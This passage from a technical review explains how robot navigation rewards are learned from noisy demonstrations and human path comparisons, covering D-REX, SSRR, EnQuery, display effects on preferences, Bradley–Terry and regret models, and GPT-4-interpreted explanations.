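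Using a penalty also prevents the robot from circling the person forever. Suppose every step of the pattern scores 0.95. If the reward were 10 × R̂, a robot that circled until the 300-step limit would collect 2,850 points. One that completed the 9.1-metre path in 91 steps would collect about 865, plus 1,000 for its progress to the goal. With the penalty, the robot loses 150 points by circling until the limit and about 46 by completing the path. The ranking can't be used to choose between the two versions, since they differ only by a constant per step.

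The researchers used the Fréchet distance to measure how well the trained policy reproduced the pattern. This is the length of the shortest lead that would let a dog walk one path and its owner the other, from start to finish, if both can change speed or stop but neither can go back. With the demonstration objective at full weight, the average distance over 100 runs was 0.41 metres. It rose to 0.46 metres when the reward model did not receive the action, and to 0.57 metres when none of the networks received the person's position.

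These numbers are encouraging but not conclusive. A robot that drove straight through the person's position would be about 1 metre from the pattern at the widest point, so 0.41 metres is clearly better than ignoring the pattern. But a robot that passed the person at half a metre, on the correct side, would score about 0.5 metres without circling. The plotted paths are better evidence for the circle, because they show the straight approach, the arc and the final turn, though with softer corners than in the demonstration. The effect of the two inputs is less clear. Removing both gave 0.49 metres, which is better than removing the person's position alone. When the person walked towards the robot, which never happened in training, the robot made a smaller circle or did not finish it.

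D-REX was built to surpass demonstrators, but here the goal is to reproduce the demonstrated pattern, so the guarantee of beating the demonstrator is irrelevant. Extrapolating beyond the demonstration could even make the result worse. If noisy runs contain more abrupt turns than clean ones, the reward model may learn that fewer abrupt turns are always better and favour a path smoother than the demonstration. That could explain the softened corners, but so could the robot's limited turning ability or the per-step penalty.

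Some of this smoothing would help with demonstrations from real users, because it could remove the wobbles of an unsteady hand. It is less likely to remove a consistent mistake. If a user always draws the path too close to a table, the clean runs will also pass too close to it, and D-REX will rank them highest.

### How performance falls with noise

All of this depends on driving getting worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simple model. Suppose the clone chooses the best action with probability β at every step, and a random action is almost never the best one. In a run of T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

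T × [1 − β × (1 − ε)]

With T = 100 and β = 0.8, a clean run contains 20 wrong actions, compared with 28 at ε = 0.1 and 36 at ε = 0.2. If the clone is already poor, noise adds few wrong actions. With β = 0.1, the same three noise levels give 90, 91 and 92.

The model accounts for the number of wrong actions but not their consequences. A random turn in an empty room does almost no harm, while the same turn beside a person may cause a collision. Noise can even improve performance. In many of the Atari games, clones without noise got stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in Breakout, so the researchers set the lowest noise level to 0.02 instead of 0. A random command might also help a cloned driving policy that freezes in a doorway.

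Even when performance does fall steadily, the ranking records only which run had more noise, and not how much more. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this leaves out. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed, and let r₂ take any value. Raising r₂ improves the prediction that the middle run beats the noisiest one, but worsens the prediction that it loses to the cleanest. The total loss is lowest when

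r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) ÷ 2

This formula does not use the noise levels. If r₁ is 10 and r₃ is 0, the middle run gets 5 whether the three noise levels are 0, 50 and 100% or 0, 1 and 100%. But a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as a clean one.

The objection is weaker for a real reward model, which cannot set each return independently. A run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean run, so a network that scores states will usually give the two similar returns. The result shows that the ranking contains no information about spacing, but not that D-REX always gets the spacing wrong.

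Chen and colleagues therefore measured how performance falls with noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. They used well-trained policies rather than clones of mediocre demonstrations. In most cases performance followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

performance = c ÷ [1 + exp(−k × (ε − x₀))] + y₀

The four constants set the height of the drop (c), its steepness (k), its midpoint (x₀) and the lowest level (y₀). With c = 100, k = −15, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, performance drops by about 4 points between noise levels of 0 and 0.1, and by about 32 points between 0.2 and 0.3. Fitted sigmoids explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under the assumption attributed to D-REX.

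Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), uses this curve to set a target return for each run. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a second network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations. The second network supplies a rough reward. The researchers add noise to the policy, score the noisy runs with the rough reward and fit a sigmoid to the scores. They then train a new reward model so that each run's return matches the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level. Because the rough reward is unreliable on noisy runs, they also developed Noisy-AIRL, a variant that adds noise during the imitation stage.

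The table shows the correlation between the learned rewards and the true reward in three simulated robot tasks. A correlation of 1 is perfect. Each reward method used noisy runs from a cloned policy and from Noisy-AIRL.

| Task | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
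| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The full method, in the last column, did best on every task, but the sigmoid accounts for only part of the improvement. It made little difference with runs from the cloned policy, and a large difference only on Ant with Noisy-AIRL. On Hopper, both reward methods failed with the cloned runs but worked well with Noisy-AIRL, so the quality of the noisy runs mattered most. An engineer who gets a poor reward from D-REX should therefore check the cloned policy before changing the loss.

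Policies trained with the full method earned 263 to 341% of the demonstrations' average return, compared with 139 to 189% for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers chose the best of five reward models using the true reward, which is not available in a real project. They also taught a robot arm to play topspin shots in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful shots were 32% faster on average than the demonstrated ones, but the researchers did not test D-REX in this experiment.

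### Demonstrators of mixed skill

D-REX treats all demonstrations as equally good and creates differences in quality artificially. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes information if some demonstrators are much better than others. They add that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in complex tasks. They also object that D-REX fixes the reward before training the policy, which may then reach states unlike any the reward model was fitted to.

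Their alternative estimates how skilled each demonstrator is. It assumes that every recorded action comes from either a good policy or a bad one, and that demonstrators differ only in how often they use the good one. A classifier learns to predict who produced each action. Suppose two people recorded equal amounts of data, and the first acted well 90% of the time and the second 10%. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, and a bad action has a 10% chance. The classifier's predictions therefore distinguish good actions from bad ones without labels. The method could still swap good and bad, so an expert checks five actions. The resulting score becomes the reward, and the researchers keep updating it while the policy trains.

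Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot tasks with six artificial demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90%. On a four-legged robot, it scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method that had no information about which actions were good. When every demonstrator acted well only 5 to 15% of the time, it still scored 5,932. They did not run D-REX, so these results do not show how large the method's advantage over D-REX would be.

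The assumption of one good policy and one bad one fits personal driving styles poorly, because styles can differ without either being worse. If one user prefers the robot to pass on the left and another on the right, this method could treat one preference as skill and the other as error. It is better suited to combining recordings from novice and experienced operators who agree on what the robot should do.

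### Checks before training on the reward

The most useful check is to plot performance against noise before fitting anything. Each noise level needs enough runs to show the spread as well as the average. De Heuvel and colleagues made such a plot with 20 runs per level and found that performance fell as noise increased. They measured performance by progress to the goal and collisions, so the plot shows that navigation got worse with noise, but not that the paths looked less like the circle. For a demonstrated style, the plot should also include the Fréchet distance to the demonstrated path.

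The spread determines how many ranked pairs are wrong. Suppose the Fréchet distance averages 0.20 metres at one noise level and 0.25 at the next, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at both. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 36% of the pairs from these two levels will have the worse match ranked higher, far above the 15% that T-REX tolerated on the hopping robot. If the noisier level averages 0.45 metres instead, only about 4% of the pairs will be wrong.

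One remedy is to discard pairs with similar noise levels. Brown and colleagues did this for the simulated robots, dropping pairs that differed by less than 0.3, and found that it made reward learning more stable. The same threshold would discard every pair in the circling study, where the whole range was 0.2, so the engineer has to choose the threshold from the plot. When the demonstrated path is known, the engineer can instead rank the noisy runs by their measured Fréchet distance and ignore the noise levels.

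Run length can also mislead the reward model. If noisy runs tend to end early in a collision, any constant positive reward will rank the runs correctly. At 0.5 per step, a clean run of 91 steps has a return of 45.5, while a noisy run that crashes after 60 steps has a return of 30. The model can then fit the ranking almost perfectly without learning anything about the style. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in two of their tasks by letting runs continue after the simulated robot had fallen. In navigation, the engineer can compare run segments of equal length and test whether a constant reward predicts the ranking of whole runs nearly as well as the learned reward.

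The D-REX experiments included a similar test, in which a policy received one point for every step it survived. In Beam Rider this policy scored 5,584, compared with 7,220 for D-REX, so survival alone accounted for much of the result. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game by doing nothing, it scored 0 and 1, compared with 248 and 801 for D-REX.

Some D-REX policies also learned to do nothing. They stayed at the start screen, collecting a small reward at every step, until Brown and colleagues added recordings of an idle player at the bottom of the ranking. Before training a navigation policy, an engineer should calculate the return for a robot that stands still until time runs out and for one that drives in circles. If either return is higher than a normal run's, the reward needs correcting. But not every stationary run should be ranked last, because a robot sometimes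 has to stop and let someone pass.

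## Collecting comparisons between robot paths

D-REX ranks runs by how much noise they contain, so its reward can reflect only what the demonstrations show. Finding out which of two competent paths a person prefers requires asking them. Each answer is a choice between two options, so it provides at most one bit of information. People also soon tire of answering, so it is worth choosing the pairs carefully.

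### What makes a query useful

If two paths have the same start, goal and obstacles, a person's choice between them has to be about the driving. If one clip instead shows the robot crossing an empty hall and the other shows it squeezing past somebody in a corridor, a person who prefers the first may dislike the close pass or may just like the hall. In *EnQuery*, de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024) add that the beginning and end of a clip tend to influence viewers too much, which matters less when both paths begin and end in the same place. In *CHOP* (2026), people also compare alternative paths for one scene, including the path the robot actually took.

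Two such paths can still differ in several ways, as the close and wide passes do in both length and clearance. Two 9-metre paths that pass at 2 metres, one on each side, would isolate the preference for a side. Clearance is harder to isolate, because a close pass as long as the wide one needs an extra bend, which the viewer may object to.

The robot should be able to drive both paths, since otherwise the answer concerns a choice it will never face. It is less clear whether both paths should also be safe. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, showed people their queries in simulation because a real robot would need a safety filter, which would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. They cite evidence that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour people reject. Leaving out collisions is reasonable if an engineered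 penalty covers them, but near misses and sudden stops should be included.

Finally, the person has to notice the difference between the paths and care about it. Merker and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what to look for. Twelve participants compared motions of a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and in some conditions a message first named the feature the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from a person. The message improved the learned reward and reduced the participants' workload. But the researchers had given participants the objectives in advance, so the study measured how well the robot recovered a known reward, not the participants' own preferences. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. In navigation, a message about distance might make people care about distance more than they otherwise would.

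### Random, uncertain and varied pairs

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random from the robot's recorded driving. Early in training, much of that driving is incoherent, and comparing two aimless runs reveals little. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, first improved the recordings by having the robot explore widely and adding 500 demonstrations driven with a keyboard, which raters judged like any other run. Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, made 1,500 comparisons of 15-second segments, which amounts to 12.5 hours of viewing at normal speed.

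The resulting robot spent 2.5% of its time within 0.3 metres of somebody when moving among ten simulated pedestrians. A version trained on the same number of comparisons, but without the demonstrations and exploration, spent 4.3%. Both versions selected queries by uncertainty, so the result shows that better recordings help but provides little evidence about the selection method.

Selecting by uncertainty means asking about pairs whose outcome the reward model cannot yet predict. There are two kinds of unpredictable pair, and only one is worth asking about. Suppose a researcher has fitted four reward models to the answers so far:

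- For the first pair, all four models give path A a 50% chance of winning.
- For the second pair, two models give path A a 90% chance and two give it 10%.

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a rule based only on how close the average is to 50% rates the pairs equally. But an answer to the first query would not favour any of the models, while an answer to the second would be strong evidence against two of them. Information gain, which accounts for this difference, is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, in bits. A 50% prediction has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a 90% prediction has 0.47, so the first query has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0 and the second 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares this measure with a simpler one, the disagreement among the models.

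Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement between reward models and found that this made performance worse in some tasks. One likely reason is that models disagree most about pairs that people find hard to judge. *S-EPOA* (2024) shows that, under simple assumptions, disagreement grows as the true returns of the two segments get closer. Suppose one reward model overestimates the difference between two returns by 0.5 and another underestimates it by 0.5. If the true difference is 3, they predict a 97% and a 92% chance that the better path is preferred. If it is 0.2, they predict 67% and 43%. The same errors produce about five times as much disagreement in the second case, so the researcher asks about two nearly equal paths. *CLARIFY* reports that people often struggle to state a clear preference between similar segments. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore favours pairs whose motions are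 easy to tell apart.

A better reward model also does not guarantee a better policy, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If the robot has already stopped spinning on the spot, learning how much people dislike spinning will hardly change how it drives. *DUO* selects queries that are uncertain, varied and relevant to the current policy.

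Variety can mean that the queries cover many situations, which keeps the researcher from asking nearly the same question repeatedly. It can also mean that the two paths within a query look different, which makes each question easier to answer. This second kind of variety was the aim of EnQuery.

### Generating different paths with EnQuery

A deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in the same state, produces only one path for a given scene. EnQuery gets around this with an ensemble of four policies. de Heuvel and colleagues first trained one policy in the usual way to reach the goal without collisions. They made four copies and trained each for another 25,000 steps. All four had the same reward, but the researchers added a diversity term to the loss of each policy i:

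diversity term = −k × (d ÷ 8 + 1/4) × Σ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the other three policies, aᵢ and aⱼ are the actions two policies choose in the same state, d is the distance to the goal in metres, and k is a fixed weight. Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign pushes the policies toward different actions.

Suppose all four policies drive at the same speed, but one turns left at 0.5 radians per second, one goes straight and two turn right at 0.5. For the policy that turns left, the squared differences are 0.25, 1 and 1, which sum to 2.25. At 6 metres from the goal, the bracket equals 1 and the term is −2.25k. At 2 metres, the bracket is 0.5 and the term is half as large. The term therefore encourages the policies to spread out more early in the trip than near the goal. Without this distance factor, the policies reached the goal less often for a similar amount of variety.

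Driving in a loop also makes a path different from the others, so the researchers deducted 2 points when the robot crossed its own path. Too much weight on diversity made success rates fall quickly. With the weight they chose, the ensemble reached the goal in 91% of runs, compared with 94% for the original policy. To make a query, they ran all four policies in one scene, discarded paths with a collision or a loop, and picked two of the remaining paths at random.

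A rule answered these queries instead of people, always choosing the path that stayed further from the simulated person at its closest point. The researchers compared EnQuery with a method, based on Christiano and colleagues', that draws random 4-second segments of one policy's driving in different scenes. With fewer than about 18 queries, the reward model trained on EnQuery's pairs predicted the rule's choices more accurately. With more queries, the segment method's reward model did better on segments but transferred poorly to whole paths, while EnQuery's model transferred well to segments.

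The researchers then used each reward model to adjust the original policy, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.06 and the navigation reward 0.94. They did this ten times for each condition, with new queries each time:

| Queries used | Average closest approach | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 1.2 m | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 15 from EnQuery | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
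| 60 from EnQuery | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 15 pairs of segments | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 60 pairs of segments | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

Fifteen EnQuery pairs had the largest effect on clearance, as intended. Oddly, 60 pairs had a smaller effect than 15, and the paper does not explain why. The distance the final policy keeps from people evidently depends on more than the number of answers used to learn its reward.

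The rule also differs from a real user in ways that probably make the method look better than it is. It never makes a mistake, and it always favours more distance, whereas the comfort ratings that Neggers and colleagues collected were already near the top of the scale at 1.1 metres. The rule also considers only distance. When a straight route was available, one of the four policies usually took it while the others meandered. A person might choose the straight path because it looks purposeful, and the reward model could then learn to reward straightness instead of clearance. Simulated answers are nevertheless standard in this field because human ones take a lot of effort to collect, as *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* notes.

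### VARIQuery and SEQUEL

VARIQuery, a 2023 method by Marta, Holk and colleagues, selects queries from existing recordings. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each stretch of driving into a short list of numbers, so that similar stretches get similar numbers. *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) describes picking queries from different clusters of these compressed recordings. The method also takes the reward model's uncertainty into account. It needs no special ensemble of policies, but it can only use paths the robot has already driven.

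*SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) creates additional labelled pairs from the ones people have answered. Somebody who prefers a path that passes at 2 metres to one that passes at 0.5 would presumably also prefer 1.85 metres to 0.65. SEQUEL makes these pairs of slightly more similar paths by blending compressed versions of the two recordings, and gives them the original answer. It avoids pairs about which the reward model is too uncertain. The researchers also tested the method with people in a simulated social navigation task.

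These extra pairs require no human effort, but they contain no new judgements. If the original answer was a mistake, SEQUEL repeats the mistake in the extra pairs. The assumption is also risky for paths that pass a person on opposite sides, because a blend of the two might go through the person.

### The same paths in virtual reality and on video

In their 2025 study of virtual reality and video, de Heuvel and colleagues put EnQuery's pairs to real people. Thirty-two took part, and the researchers excluded one because of a technical fault. The remaining 31 were 24.6 years old on average. Each received 25 queries from a pool of 500 and answered the same 25 in three displays:

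- In virtual reality, the participant stood in the scene at the bystander's position.
- The first-person video showed the view from the same position and followed the robot.
- The top-down video showed the whole route from above, with a wooden mannequin as the bystander.

This produced 31 × 25 × 3 = 2,325 answers. The displays appeared in random order, as did the queries within each. The two paths played one after the other, without markers for the start or goal. Participants then had to choose one and could not replay the paths.

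Participants felt more confident in virtual reality than with either video. They also found it easier to express their preferences and understand the space in virtual reality than with the first-person video. About 81% ranked virtual reality as the most useful display for rating the robot. These results do not show that their answers were more consistent.

On average, participants chose the same path in virtual reality and the top-down video for 69.2% of queries. The figure was 68.6% for virtual reality and the first-person video, and 67.0% for the two videos. A typical participant therefore chose a different path on about eight of the 25 queries when the display changed. Agreement varied a lot between participants, with standard deviations of 10 to 14 percentage points.

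De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between displays and that researchers should use one display throughout. The advice is sound, but the agreement figures do not establish that the display caused the changes, because nobody answered the same query twice in the same display. If every participant had a fixed preference for each pair and picked the preferred path 80% of the time in any display, two answers would both reflect the preference 64% of the time (0.8²) and both go against it 4% of the time (0.2²), so they would match 68% of the time. That is almost exactly what the study found, and it assumes the display has no effect. The similarity of the three figures also fits this explanation. If viewpoint mattered a great deal, agreement should have been highest between virtual reality and the first-person video, which share a viewpoint, but it was not highest for that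 pair.

The direction of the changes is better evidence for an effect. When participants changed their answers, they tended to choose shorter and more direct paths on video than in virtual reality, and these paths sometimes passed closer to the bystander. They also chose more direct paths in the top-down video than in the first-person one. If participants had only made mistakes equally often in every display, the changes would have cancelled out. But the researchers did not run significance tests on these shifts, because they had not controlled how the two paths in each pair differed. The shifts could also arise if people made more mistakes with the videos.

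The researchers then trained a reward model on the 775 answers from each display, and a policy on each reward model. They compared the three policies with a baseline trained on the navigation reward alone, over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Source of the answers | Average closest approach | Path length | Collisions | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% | 3.2 rad |
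| Top-down video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% | 3.1 rad |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 4.9% | 4.1 rad |
| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 5.2% | 2.8 rad |

Two of the three policies trained on human answers behaved as those answers would suggest. The virtual-reality policy kept 8 centimetres further from the person than the baseline, and the top-down policy came 5 centimetres closer. The first-person policy took the longest and most winding routes, even though people chose shorter and more direct paths with first-person video than in virtual reality. All three policies turned more in total than the baseline, although the paper describes them as smoother.

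The collision rates correspond to 49 to 58 collisions in 1,000 runs. Two such counts typically differ by about ten through chance alone, so these rates do not show that any policy was safer. The differences in clearance and path length are harder to judge because the paper reports results for only one policy per display, and retraining with the same answers might have changed clearance and path length by a similar amount.

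### A collection protocol

The following protocol avoids most of these problems at little extra cost:

1. Fix the viewpoint before collecting anything, and use it for everyone. Virtual reality is the natural choice if the answers are meant to represent people standing near the robot.
2. Randomise the order of the queries and which path plays first. Otherwise, a habit of choosing the second clip will look like a preference for whatever it shows.
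3. Repeat some queries in the same display, with the two paths in the opposite order. If each of 31 people repeats five queries, the 155 repeats measure self-agreement to within about 7 percentage points. In the interface study, a rate of 90% would have pointed to an effect of the display, and a rate near 68% would have pointed to ordinary inconsistency.
4. Allow "no preference". In a study of robot motion clips, *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), participants answered on a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 for no preference. The reported win rates imply that about 13% of answers were ties. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie as half a win for each path. A separate option for "both unacceptable" is also useful, because a tie between two bad paths looks the same as a tie between two good ones.
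5. Record who gave each answer, using a code instead of a name. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* warns that averaging over people with different preferences leads to inaccurate rewards. If half the participants want the robot to pass on the left and half on the right, the pooled answers will suggest that nobody minds. With the codes, an engineer can find the two groups and fit a reward to each.

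## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and checking it

Suppose a person prefers a 2-metre detour to a close pass, but prefers the close pass to a 4-metre detour. They dislike a close pass as much as some amount of extra driving between 2 and 4 metres. A third comparison, with a 3-metre detour, would halve that range. Fitting a reward model extends this reasoning to many features at once, and to people who sometimes contradict themselves.

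### Two features and a few answers

To allow for contradictions, write the reward of a path as

R = −β × (extra metres + c × number of close passes)

Here c is the penalty for a close pass, in metres, and β determines how reliably the person chooses the better path. The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds of each choice equal to the difference in reward. That gives β × (c − 2) for choosing the 2-metre detour over the close pass, and β × (4 − c) for choosing the close pass over the 4-metre detour.

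Suppose the person sees each query ten times and gives the answer above eight times. The log odds are then ln(8/2) = 1.39, and setting both expressions equal to this gives c = 3 and β = 1.39. If the person had instead chosen the 2-metre detour nine times and the close pass seven times in the other query, c would be 3.4. Inconsistent answers are useful because how often the person chooses each path indicates how strongly they prefer it. With only one answer to each query, every c between 2 and 4 fits, and the loss keeps falling as β grows because a larger β raises the predicted probability of both answers. Designers therefore often add a penalty for large rewards.

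The result holds only for the kind of close pass in the clips. The person might consider a faster robot passing at the same distance as bad as 5 metres of extra travel. The designer could add speed as a third feature, as well as the side of the pass and the bystander's direction of gaze, but has to think of each one. A neural network can find useful combinations of its inputs without this help, although it can also find misleading ones.

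### The same fit with a neural network

The network takes a description of one time step and outputs a single reward for that step. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), the inputs include progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle, and the network has one hidden layer of 256 units. Adding up the rewards over each clip gives the two returns in the Bradley–Terry formula.

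The person judges the whole clip, so training has to work out which steps made it worse. If a close pass lasts 5 steps of a 50-step clip, a penalty of 0.6 on each of those steps explains the answer as well as a penalty of 0.06 on all 50. Only other comparisons, in which the rest of the clip varies, can distinguish the two. Nayak and colleagues also multiply each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that came before it. A near miss 22 steps into a clip therefore counts about a tenth as much as one at the start, though the person watching presumably minds both.

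If y is the label for clip A and P is the predicted chance that the person prefers A, the loss is

loss = −[y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)]

The label y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. It can also take values in between, which makes it a soft label. With y = 0.7, the loss is lowest when P is 0.7, so training stops widening the gap between the two returns once A's exceeds B's by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With y = 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it.

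Engineers often fit several networks to different random samples of the answers and average their outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did. They have to rescale the outputs first because their scales may differ. Disagreement among the networks suggests that the driving is unfamiliar, but agreement is weaker evidence that the outputs are reliable, because all the networks may have learned the same misleading pattern.

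The usual test is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the chosen path the higher return. Small samples make this figure unreliable. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 queries and kept 10% for validation, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Human inconsistency also limits accuracy. If people pick the path they like better 80% of the time, a perfect reward model will score about 80%, and less if the test answers come from a different display. An accuracy of 98% on real human answers is therefore a reason to check for a leak between the training and test sets.

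### Judging the outcome or the decision

All of this assumes that people add up the rewards within a clip and tend to choose the larger sum, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They argue that people also consider where the robot is heading. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much worse off the clip leaves the robot compared with the best driving from the same start:

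regret = best return from the start − (return within the clip + best return from the end)

The two models can rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Suppose the reward is −1 per metre, −3 for passing close to a person, and −0.5 for the sharp turn at the start of a detour. The goal is 8 metres away. Driving straight there past the person gives a total reward of −11, and a 10-metre route around them gives −10.5, so the detour is slightly better.

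- In clip A, the robot drives 3 metres straight at the person, and the clip ends just after the last chance to turn away. The partial return is −3. The best return from there is −8, because the close pass is now unavoidable, so the regret is −10.5 − (−3 − 8) = 0.5.
- In clip B, the robot turns and drives the first 3 metres of the detour. The partial return is −3.5 and the best return from there is −7, so the regret is 0.

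The partial-return model gives clip A a 62% chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives clip B a 62% chance. Most people who watched a robot drive at someone would presumably choose B.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known costs and then asked them to compare short drives. On 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average test loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few answers. With 181 or more answers, the rewards learned with either model always led to near-optimal driving.

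Regret is harder to use because the best possible return from each state changes whenever the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues approximated this return by combining estimates from a set of policies trained in advance, using a reward that was a weighted sum of features. An engineer can often avoid the problem by showing people whole paths with the same start and goal, as EnQuery does. The two preference models then make identical predictions if nothing in the scene moves unpredictably.

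If people's answers follow regret but the engineer fits partial return, the network learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, according to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. A perfect estimate would give the best action a reward of 0 everywhere, and a robot trained on it would still learn the best policy, probably faster. An imperfect estimate may give a small positive total to driving in a loop, in which case the robot never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will try to end the run even when it should keep going. One remedy is to extend clips that end early with extra steps that earn 0. In small grid worlds, this reduced the error without eliminating it.

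### Changing the question to fit the model

Instead of changing the model to fit people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer. They used a similar delivery game and tested three methods:

- Displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved answers strongly towards the displayed quantity. Nobody could do this in a real project, because it requires the reward that the answers are supposed to reveal.
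- Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked in the game they had trained on. In a second game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret, which participants found tiring to work out.
- Rewording the question had a small effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced a shift towards regret that could easily have been chance.

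The last two experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, but rewording the questions takes no extra work, and rewards learned from the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often. The risk for navigation is that the new wording changes what people judge. A bystander asked about decision-making may judge how competent the robot looks, while the engineer wanted to know how comfortable the bystander felt. This could not happen in the delivery game, because the researchers had told everyone what to value.

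### Choices between uncertain outcomes

A clip shows one outcome, but the same manoeuvre among moving people can end in several. The standard assumption is that people weigh each outcome by its probability, and experiments in behavioural economics contradict it. People tend to give rare disasters too much weight and to mind losses more than they value equal gains. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, describes both tendencies with formulas. One of them replaces a probability p with a decision weight:

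w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^δ)

With Tversky and Kahneman's value of 0.69 for losses, a 2% chance of a collision gets a weight of about 8%. The theory also multiplies losses by 2.25, so a 2% chance of losing one point feels almost nine times as bad as the expected loss, while a certain loss of one point feels only 2.25 times as bad. If a learner is built to assume that people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities, it will explain a person's avoidance of the 2% risk by rating the outcome almost nine times worse. That rating overstates how bad the outcome is whenever it is likely.

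In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this error matters in social navigation. They simulated corridors, junctions, doorways and open spaces with moving pedestrians. In each scene the robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers ran each action 50 times to see its possible outcomes. They described each outcome by five features: clearance, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress, smoothness and the number of collisions.

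Synthetic teachers then compared actions using fixed weights for these features. One teacher averaged the outcomes, and two followed prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values and the other with stronger distortions. For each teacher, the researchers fitted one learner that assumed averaging and one that assumed prospect theory, and measured how much worse each learner's chosen action was than the teacher's in new scenes. The averaging learner did best with the averaging teacher. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the averaging learner levelled off at a higher error.

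The design almost guarantees this pattern, since each winning learner used the formula that had produced its data. But the study does show that the wrong assumption leaves an error that more answers do not remove. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested human participants, so it is not known whether people judge robots this way. Such a test would also need a new kind of query, because a person cannot overweight a 2% risk after watching a single clip in which nothing happened.

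### Asking people for their reasons

People can usually say why they chose a path, so *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets them add a written explanation after each comparison and uses the language model GPT-4 to interpret it. Suppose someone prefers a clip because the robot "moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 picks the relevant feature from a list of three (speed, distance to people and distance to the goal) and notes that the person liked a low value. Software then finds the slowest stretch of the preferred clip, and an extra term in the loss raises the reward there. Criticism lowers the reward for the corresponding stretch. This directly addresses the problem of blame by identifying which steps mattered.

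Forty online participants each compared 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot driving between three people to reach a star. Half could also give reasons, and did so for 61% of the pairs on which they had a preference. Training with reasons levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for comparisons alone. When Holk and colleagues used only the safety-related features, the robot tended more strongly to avoid people throughout training.

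GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on the feature 86% of the time, on whether the comment was positive or negative 77% of the time, and on high or low 80% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 35 items, so they are rough. About 12% of the features GPT-4 reported were ones the participant had not mentioned. Many of these errors agreed with the task description in the prompt, which suggests that GPT-4 sometimes added preferences that the task implied a person should have.

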